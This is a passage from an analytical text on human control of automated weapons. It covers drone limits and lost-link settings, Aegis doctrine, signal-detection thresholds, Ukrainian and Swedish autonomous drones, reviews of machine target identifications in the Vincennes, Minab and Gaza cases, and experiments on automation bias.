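| Lost link | Fly home unless an operator has already marked a target | Jamming also spoils the navigation needed to get home |

The limits on target type and area depend on each other. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone set to attack T-72s can't distinguish Russian ones from Ukrainian ones by shape. The operator has to rely on the area limit for that, because a T-72 ten kilometres behind Russian lines is probably Russian. If Ukrainian troops then break through into that area, the drone may attack a Ukrainian T-72, even though its software recognises T-72s as well as it did before.

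A limit on the number of shots is useful because software repeats its mistakes. A soldier who fires at the wrong lorry may realise it and be more careful with the next, but a group of drones with a bad targeting criterion will treat every similar lorry the same way until someone changes the criterion.

A drone's lost-link setting, which determines what it does when it loses contact with its operator, can undo the other limits. A drone that waits for an operator's approval is at level 5 on Sheridan's scale. If its lost-link setting lets it look for targets and attack them, an enemy can move it to level 10 by jamming the link. More cautious settings have the drone circle until the link returns, land, fly home, or continue only against a target an operator has already marked.

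### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

On an Aegis ship, much of this work consists of writing doctrine statements, each of which pairs a set of conditions with an action. The real ones are secret, but an invented example might be to fire two missiles at any track that is within 15 miles, below 200 feet, faster than 450 knots, closing on the ship from the north-east and not answering as a friend. Other statements only give a track an identity, but they can be just as important because a firing rule may depend on that identity.

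Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for the book *Army of None* (2018), gives one of the fuller public accounts. The crew prepares statements in advance, based on the rules of engagement and intelligence about the missiles and aircraft the ship may meet, and the captain approves them. Approved statements can stay inactive in the system. In a fight, the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons from the combat information centre, has the crew activate the relevant ones on the captain's authority.

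Scharre describes four modes. In the manual, semi-automatic and "Auto SM" modes, the system does progressively more of the work, but a person still decides whether to fire. In "Auto-Special" mode, the system fires at any track that meets an active statement unless someone stops it, which is roughly level 6.

The crew can stop it by deactivating the statement, by correcting a track's identity, or by turning the fire inhibit switch, a key that blocks all launches. An order to hold fire also applies to missiles already in the air, if the crew can keep them from hitting. How useful these measures are depends on the time left. Against a sea-skimming missile, the crew has 82 seconds at best, minus the time it takes someone to notice the system's mistake.

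The crew also has to know what is switched on. If one watch team activates a statement during an alarm and goes off duty an hour later without mentioning it, the next team may not realize that the ship will fire by itself. US policy, as annotated by CNAS (2023), requires displays that show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, along with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) says that an interface lets operators monitor a distant system and retake control, but that how well this works depends on training, the context of use and difficulties specific to machine learning. One such difficulty is that a screen can display "faster than 450 knots" but can't display in the same way what a neural network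 has learned to treat as a missile launcher.

### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders had a shorthand for this kind of permission long before they had software to enter it into. A commander sets a weapons control status:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets recognised as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not recognised as friendly.

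Weapons tight and weapons free differ in whether a battery may fire at unidentified targets. If a battery is tracking two hostile aircraft, three friendly ones and five unidentified ones, it may fire only at the two hostile aircraft under weapons tight, but also at the five unidentified ones under weapons free. Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of target. Weapons free is easier to justify for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, because an unidentified aircraft may be carrying civilians.

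A commentary in The American Mind proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. Tight or free would be defensible against missiles too fast for human reactions, while hold would apply in a crowded city, where a person would have to authorise each engagement. The idea is attractive because officers already know the terms. But the usual definition of hold permits self-defence without an order, so a machine under weapons hold would still need a rule for what counts as an attack on it, unless the commander also removed that exception. The phrase "recognised as hostile" is also meant for people to apply, so somebody has to decide how much evidence counts as recognition before a machine can use it.

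### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a system must either fire on a track or leave it alone. It can make two mistakes: firing on a harmless track, at a cost *F*, or sparing a hostile one, at a cost *M*. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of such tracks that are hostile. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often hostile tracks produce the evidence in question than harmless tracks do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this track is hostile are:

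odds = *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If correct decisions cost nothing, firing has the lower expected cost when these odds, multiplied by *M*, exceed *F*. Rearranging gives the rule of signal detection theory, which engineers worked out for radar in the 1950s:

fire if *L* > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

The table shows what the rule demands in four cases.

| Hostile tracks | Relative cost of the mistakes | Evidence must favour "hostile" by more than |
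|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 999 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | Equal | 9 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wrongly firing is 10 times worse | 9,990 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | Sparing a hostile is 10 times worse | 0.9 to 1 |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for a peacetime patrol is 111 times as high as for a sea where one track in ten is an enemy. In the last row the threshold falls below 1, so the system should fire even on a track it has no evidence about. This is in effect "weapons free", and it is the right policy under those assumptions. Settings that suit a war are therefore wrong for peacetime, even on the same ship with the same radar.

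Suppose an identification program flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and only 1 per cent of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95. If one track in ten is hostile, about 91 per cent of flagged tracks are hostile. If only one in 1,000 is hostile, that figure drops to about 9 per cent, so most flagged tracks are harmless even though the program has the same error rates.

Few single clues reach 999 to 1, so a system has to combine several. If a fast, direct approach is 10 times as common among hostile tracks as among others, silence on the identification radio is 5 times as common, and straying from an air corridor is 20 times as common, the three ratios multiply to 1,000. But multiplying them is valid only if the clues are independent. An electrical failure might cause an airliner both to go silent and to stray from its corridor, and multiplying would then count one fault as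 two pieces of evidence.

A confidence score from image-recognition software has a related problem. Suppose half the pictures a program learned from showed military vehicles, and it is right nine times in ten when its score is 0.9. An operator who sets the threshold at "90 per cent confident" might not realise that, on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, a vehicle scoring 0.9 has only about a one in twelve chance of being military.

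The base rate depends on the kind of track as well as on whether there is a war. When USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats. Wartime assumptions were reasonable for the boats but much less so for aircraft on a civil air route. In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were based on such missiles from all over the world, and should have been much tighter to match the known threat from Iraq.

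People must supply the rule's two inputs, the base rate and the relative weight of the two losses. Nobody knows the base rate exactly on the first night of a war, and people will disagree about how many lost sailors equal a lost airliner. A tenfold error in either number shifts the threshold tenfold. Still, anyone who enters a threshold has implicitly chosen both numbers, and writing them down at least lets someone else object to them. Where there is time, a system can also have two thresholds and send the doubtful tracks between them to a person.

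### A drone that chose its target inside a drawn map

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish test in which a drone selected what to attack but relied on a map that people had drawn. The test took place in January, according to InternetUA's summary of that report, *Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026). A small BAE Systems ALMA drone running Scaleout software flew over a test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its parameters and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by with an unbroken link throughout but never took over.

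Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how a system like this works, using a winter test at Karlskoga with a different drone, the Airolit S1. A vision program labels objects in the camera image. The software estimates each object's distance by comparing its apparent size with the known size of that type of vehicle, and averages repeated sightings until the position is accurate to within a metre or two. It then scores every object with a weighted formula, and the drone flies towards the one with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of the target, it goes to the last known position and looks again. It closes in once it has found the target with enough confidence.

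The choice of target therefore depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the formula multiplies a vehicle's value by the software's confidence, with missile launchers valued at 10 and radar vehicles at 7. A launcher seen at 60 per cent confidence scores 6.0 and a radar vehicle seen at 90 per cent scores 6.3, so the drone attacks the radar vehicle. The commander may have wanted the launcher in every case. Choosing to multiply the two numbers was a tactical decision, though perhaps the person who made it didn't think of it as one. Scaleout also says the drone can switch in mid-flight to a higher-priority target that comes into view, without asking the operator.

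A successful strike on a test range, with a pilot ready to take over, shows that a small drone can do all this, but it gives almost no information about how often the drone would choose the wrong target on a road with civilian traffic. Weapons that find their own targets are not new. InternetUA notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. But Harpy homes in on radar transmissions, which farm lorries don't emit. The Swedish drone judged targets by their appearance, which made the map much more important.

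### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine lets drones act without their pilots because of jamming. A small attack drone is most likely to lose its radio link near the target, where it flies low and may be close to a jammer. If the link breaks and the drone has no guidance of its own, it usually misses.

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and marks the target through the drone's camera, and the software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters that such drones could keep flying at the target after the pilot had lost contact with the drone. One pilot, call sign Mex, had hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without the software. By August 2026, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete a mission this way,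 according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). A unit that used to need five to ten drones per success would then need fewer than two on average. However, people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed work and that its performance varied with battlefield conditions. A higher hit rate also doesn't establish that the drones hit the right targets, since that depends mostly on the pilot.

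In this arrangement, the human makes the decision shortly before the strike. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour, that takes 4 to 36 seconds. A civilian could walk into view in that time, but even a pilot with a working link might not manage to turn the drone away.

The pilot's choice is less exact than "human-chosen target" suggests, though. Mex said the software had learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed the marker while approaching a car from two or three kilometres away, it would adjust to the car. This helps when the pilot's aim is slightly off, but if two cars are close together, the software could pick the wrong one. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, a speaker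 praises AI for spotting, from a kilometre away, a target that a person might not even see. A pilot who marks something only because the software has drawn a box around it is approving the software's suggestion.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the defence ministry's account of "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, where the onboard computer takes over, identifies military equipment from learned patterns, marks a valid target and dives at it. Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike, and Small Wars Journal reports that the country's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But the ministry's account does not mention the operator confirming the individual target. Either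 the ministry left that step out, or the human decision is the choice of square, which is much closer to the Swedish test than to Mex and the tank.

Ukraine accuses Russia of letting software choose targets as well. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI selected the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found unencrypted, still-readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. The investigators work for one side in the war, but if they are right, the case shows that limits set in advance protect civilians only if the people who set them intend to. It also shows that settings can leave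 a record, so investigators may be able to recover what the software was set to detect, even though they can't recover what a pilot was thinking.

### When the situation changes after launch

Some writers think that commanding machines in advance is the right model because armies already command people this way. Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates a purpose and some limits, and they work out the method. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want something similar for machines, and argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and a micro-managing operator. Devitt (2023), in an earlier *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", through which someone would take responsibility before the machine acted. They are modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would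 accept if they could no longer speak.

These comparisons also show the difficulty of setting limits in advance. When a patient's directive doesn't fit the circumstances, a doctor or a relative has to interpret it. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a lorry park will normally stop on finding refugees asleep there, because the lieutenant knows what the order was for. Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles.

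Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the opposite position, that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use, and that armies may have to run such weapons at human speed. That is too strong for Phalanx, which cannot do its job at human speed. A missile that was a threat when the gun detected it will still be a threat 12 seconds later, so a decision made in advance loses very little. The argument is much stronger for a drone that searches for two hours, because the situation can change after the decision is made.

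Control in advance works only as long as conditions match the assumptions behind the settings. Land mines are an old example of how it fails. The people who lay a mine choose its location and the pressure that sets it off, and have no control after that. They may be right for a month that only soldiers will walk there, but when the front moves and farmers return, the mine will detonate under them too. Some newer mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

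Testing doesn't remove the problem. CCW GGE (2019), a working paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well people can know in advance what it will do in a particular circumstance). A drone can hit what it recognises 98 times in 100 and still be unpredictable, because nobody knows which vehicles it will meet. The enemy can also change the circumstances on purpose. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukrainian recognition software. Scaleout acknowledges that a recognition model that isn't updated performs worse against camouflage, in Arctic conditions and on new types of target.

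Limits on area and time reduce the risk in a way that anyone can calculate. A car at 60 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre a minute. To be sure that no new car will be in the search area 15 minutes from now, somebody has to check the roads for 15 kilometres around it. For two hours, they would have to check 120 kilometres around it, which is hopeless. If certainty is out of reach, the average number of harmless newcomers that the drone mistakes for targets is roughly:

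wrong matches = arrivals per km² per hour × area × hours × false-match rate

Suppose one civilian vehicle arrives per hour in every 20 square kilometres, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets. A drone searching a box 20 kilometres on each side for two hours will encounter about 40 arriving vehicles and make 0.4 wrong matches per flight. If it searches a box 5 kilometres on each side for 15 minutes, it will make about one wrong match every 320 flights. A narrower target type would also help by lowering the false-match rate, but that rate is the least certain of these numbers because the tests may not have included the current weather or vehicle paint. If the rate is ten times worse than the tests suggested, the drone will make four wrong matches per flight in the large box and about one every 32 flights in the small one.

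The small box requires reconnaissance, because someone has to know where the launcher is to within a few kilometres. The drone must also be able to work out its own position, and the jamming that cuts the radio link often disrupts satellite navigation too. Ukraine's middle-strike drones get round this by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures, which could go wrong over snow or flooded fields. A time limit is simpler to enforce, since the drone's clock needs no outside signal.

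## Checking uncertain machine identifications

However carefully people set limits in advance, some objects will be borderline, such as a lorry that looks a little like a launcher or an aircraft slightly outside its corridor. Many systems pass these cases to a person, which helps only if the person can find out what the machine got wrong.

### What the reviewer does

Suppose software searches drone video for missile launchers and gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1. It drops anything below 0.2, puts anything above 0.9 on the target list and sends the rest to an analyst. A vehicle under some trees beside a farm scores 0.6. The analyst looks for evidence that the video can't supply. An infrared camera may show whether the engine is warm, and a radio receiver may pick up military transmissions. The analyst can also check whether the wheel tracks lead to a barn. Intelligence reports might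 show that a launcher unit was in the valley that week, or that it has left. The analyst then confirms the identification, rejects it, or waits and sends the drone to film the vehicle from the other side.

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory review, describes the same division of work, in which software detects an object and a person judges its significance. But the analyst sees only the cases that the software scored as doubtful. A milk tanker that scores 0.95 goes onto the list unchecked, and a launcher that scores 0.1 is dropped. An army can have people approve the high scores as well, but the queue then grows and analysts have less time for each case.

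### Why a review can leave most of the errors in place

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects, 10 of which are hostile. On average, it flags 95 per cent of the hostile objects, or 9.5, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or 19.8. It classifies about 98 per cent of the objects correctly, but only about a third of its roughly 29 alerts are right because so few objects are hostile.

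The table shows what different reviewers would do with those alerts.

| Reviewer | Real targets approved | False alerts approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Accepts every real target and 90% of false alerts | 9.5 | 17.8 | 35% |
| Accepts 90% of real targets and 50% of false alerts | 8.6 | 9.9 | 46% |
| Accepts 90% of real targets and 10% of false alerts | 8.6 | 2.0 | 81% |

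A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of the 20 false alerts removes only about 2 of them. Even with a human in the loop, nearly two-thirds of the system's approved targets are still harmless.

A trained analyst could accept so many false alerts because they come from the 20 harmless objects out of 990 that look most like targets. A reviewer who studies the same picture as the software will often make the same mistake, and a second reviewer with that picture may not help much. Reviewers also cannot recover the one in twenty hostile objects that the software misses, because those objects trigger no alert.

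### USS Vincennes

A person can also make a wrong decision from correct machine output. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military jets. The Airbus had left for Dubai 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

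The ship's Aegis system recorded that, at the time of the launch, the aircraft was climbing through about 12,000 feet at some 380 knots, inside a civil air route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, explained much of the difference between the recorded data and the crew's reports. The F-14 identification came from a sailor who read a military code on a console for identification signals, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The operator had to keep a marker on an aircraft's position to read its reply. The investigators thought the marker had probably stayed over Bandar Abbas after the airliner left, in which case the console would have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked a list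 of commercial flights but missed Flight 655.

Altitude was also hard to check. The large screens in the combat information centre showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. A small display gave the altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. The aircraft's track number had also changed shortly after take-off. Later analysts suggested that the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If so, anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead.

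The crew of Vincennes had chances to stop. One officer called out that the track might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Fogarty's report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. After hearing "F-14" early on, the crew seems to have interpreted later readings to fit that identification.

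*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the case as one of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this output. This overstates what Aegis did and misdescribes the crew's mistake. Aegis measured the climb and received the civilian code, but it did not label the track an airliner. The crew began with the label "unknown, assumed enemy", which was standard for aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. The civilian code did not rule out a military aircraft, which can send one too. There is little sign that anybody weighed the altitude reading and decided to distrust it, and the people who most needed the reading heard a wrong version from a colleague.

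### What experiments have found

The Vincennes incident involved only one crew, but experiments can measure how often people misuse a machine's advice and whether they rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Some students also followed the computer's advice when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

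Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applied such findings to military decision aids in a 2004 paper. She argued that people tend to stop looking for evidence against a solution once a computer has offered it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation for urgent decisions in changing conditions, and favoured designs in which the operator helps work out the answer. That advice is hard to apply to Phalanx, which has only seconds to act.

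In the largest experiment on military identification, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn taught 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

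When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not its limits. They may be right, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to defer to an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

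In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. As an unadjusted share of all the easier rounds, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer, as a sensible reviewer should be, when the adviser was well tested than when it was still in training.

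The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. It covers 516 cadet rounds, and counting every easier round with AI advice would give about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). The result on wrong advice is more reliable, but it comes from students at a screen who were not under fire, and the design could not detect errors of omission.

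Other experiments divided the work between person and machine. In one, described in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013), robotic vehicles moved through a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The three jobs were to spot a significant object and stop the robot, to identify the object, and to choose a response under the rules of engagement. Operators who did all three by hand spotted 37 per cent of the objects. Detection rose to 67 per cent in the autonomous condition, where software did all three jobs and the operator could override its identifications and responses. It was 58 per cent in the collaborative condition, where the operator identified the objects and software did the rest.

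Software did the detecting in both conditions, so the operator's eyesight can't explain the difference between 67 and 58, and the difference doesn't show that human help made detection worse. The numbers do support leaving the first search to the machine. The collaborative arrangement worked best for interpreting what the robot had found, except when the operator was overloaded.

A second experiment compared approval with veto, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, using software that chose the right response to pedestrians either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Operators who could veto the software's choices did better overall than those who had to approve them. Those asked for approval tended to second-guess the software even when it was highly reliable. This suggests that requiring approval is not always safer, but a weapon that fires unless vetoed is much more dangerous than a robot that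 carries on unless vetoed.

Barnes and colleagues also found that false alarms did less harm than misses in a study of RoboLeader, a software assistant for directing several robots, which made too many of one or the other. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, because people start to ignore an assistant that often raises false alarms. In this study, operators could check each alarm with a quick look at the map. When the assistant missed problems instead, they had to keep watching the map and neglected the search for targets. People can evidently tolerate many false alarms if each one is quick to check.

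### Maven and the school in Minab

Checking whether a building still belongs to an enemy takes more than a glance at a map. US forces had to make a very large number of such checks in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They relied on the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them and propose weapons, and it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

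O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within about a month. If 20 people split the review of 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift, each would have 50 targets and a little over 14 minutes per target. This is only an illustration, because staff can review fixed targets before a war starts. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, nevertheless told O'Connor that reviewers have "exceedingly small" windows of time and that mistakes will follow.

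The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

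Public evidence shows that the building hit in Minab was recognisable as a school. It stood on land that had once belonged to a Guard compound, but satellite images from years before the strike showed dividing walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website.

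What happened inside the US military is known only from unnamed officials and other unnamed sources. Chennamkulath, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed a Guard facility. Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, Minab resembles Vincennes in that a machine displayed correct information and people did not act on it.

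Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) has a stronger headline than its summary, which lists reliance on Maven as one contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources, however, blamed human analysts, and officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

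Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. According to Oman Observer, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly.

The conflicting accounts of the strike can be reconciled if the database listed the school as a Guard facility. Maven could then have recommended the school while working as designed, and a person who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that it matched. Albergotti explains that human reviewers normally look over such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if they notice something odd. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer with only a current image and an old label would have had little reason to request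 the comparison, so the check that could have exposed the error depended on someone already suspecting it.

Albergotti argues from this that AI could have prevented the strike, because software can compare images or search the web for a school far faster than an analyst. That is plausible, but an army would have to use the software to look for reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

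### Review times in Gaza

The best-known allegation of hasty review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender that dealt with people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

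If the officers are right, the system would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 by mistake, and the review would have caught hardly any of those errors. Checking a target's sex can reveal that a woman was mistaken for a male militant, but not that a male teacher was marked because his name is similar to a militant's or because he inherited a militant's phone.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Analysts, it said, had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main decision was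 the choice of that threshold rather than the review.

The systems' existence and their use in finding targets are not in dispute. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent are allegations by people who say they took part, and the claim of independent examination comes from the army they served in. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers refused would show who is right, but the public has not seen any.

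### What a real check requires

A reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the machine. In Minab, comparing a recent satellite image with an old one could have provided this, but rechecking the targeting database could not. In the example of 1,000 objects, suppose a separate sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts and only 5 per cent of the false ones. If the reviewer approves only the alerts that the second sensor confirms, about 8.6 real targets and one false one remain. The gain disappears if that sensor tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

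Barnes and colleagues report that in convoy simulations with RoboLeader, short explanations of the software's reasoning reduced people's misuse of it, but superfluous detail made their performance worse. An officer with only a few minutes might find "last verified in 2016" more useful than a page of scores.

Reviewers also need time to use the evidence. Reviewing 29 alerts takes less than 10 minutes at 20 seconds each, but nearly five hours at 10 minutes each. The Vincennes crew had only minutes to decide whether an aircraft was attacking, and they could have died if they had waited. A building that has stood for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so a limit of only minutes to review it is the commander's choice.

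The reviewer must be able to reject an identification. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification and an argument with a senior officer, tired reviewers will approve. On the USS Vincennes, an officer raised the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner, but the procedure did not require the crew to resolve the doubt before firing. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can produce the same errors as automation bias if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual reviewers would not fix errors that come from the procedures.

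Finally, someone has to measure how often reviewers reject alerts. With the software in the example, a good reviewer should reject about two in three. If a team approves 28 out of 29, either the software is much better than its tests suggested or the team is not really checking. The right rejection rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careful, because a person who rejected two-thirds of the alerts at random would have the same rate and throw out most of the real targets.

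Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, which tests the screeners and helps keep them alert on long shifts. A targeting team could similarly add known schools and clinics with out-of-date labels to its practice queue and count how many the reviewers approve as targets. Real strikes need checking as well. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answer was right, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

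## Watching an automatic system and stepping in

A supervisor watching a weapon during an engagement has to notice a mistake and intervene before the weapon fires, or at least before the missile reaches its target, whereas an analyst who doubts an entry on a target list can often ask for another image and decide the next day.

### The time an intervention takes

To step in, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The action then has to take effect. A veto works only if:

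notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time available

The available time starts when the supervisor could first see a sign of the mistake and ends at the last moment anyone can change the outcome. The table applies this to two systems that fire unless someone stops them, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. One is a drone that announces it will attack a lorry in 90 seconds. The other is an early Phalanx gun in automatic mode with a friendly jet flying towards it at 300 metres per second. The times for each step are invented, but the 12 seconds comes from the earlier calculation of the gap between detection and firing.

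| Step | Drone and lorry | Phalanx and friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 s | 3 s |
| Understand | 35 s | 7 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 3 s |
| Act | 3 s | 1 s |
| Take effect | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **60 s** | **14.5 s** |
| **Time available** | **90 s** | **12 s** |

The drone operator can step in with half a minute to spare. The Phalanx operator is alert and reacts much faster, but is still 2.5 seconds too late, so has a veto in name only.

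Even the drone operator has less time to spare than it seems. If the operator is busy on the radio for the first 40 seconds, the total rises to 100 seconds and the lorry is hit. If a veto has to work 99 times in 100, planning around the average response time leaves too little time for the slow cases. A better button wouldn't help much, because pressing it is already one of the shortest steps. Supervisors spend most of the time understanding the situation, and that depends on what they knew before the trouble started.

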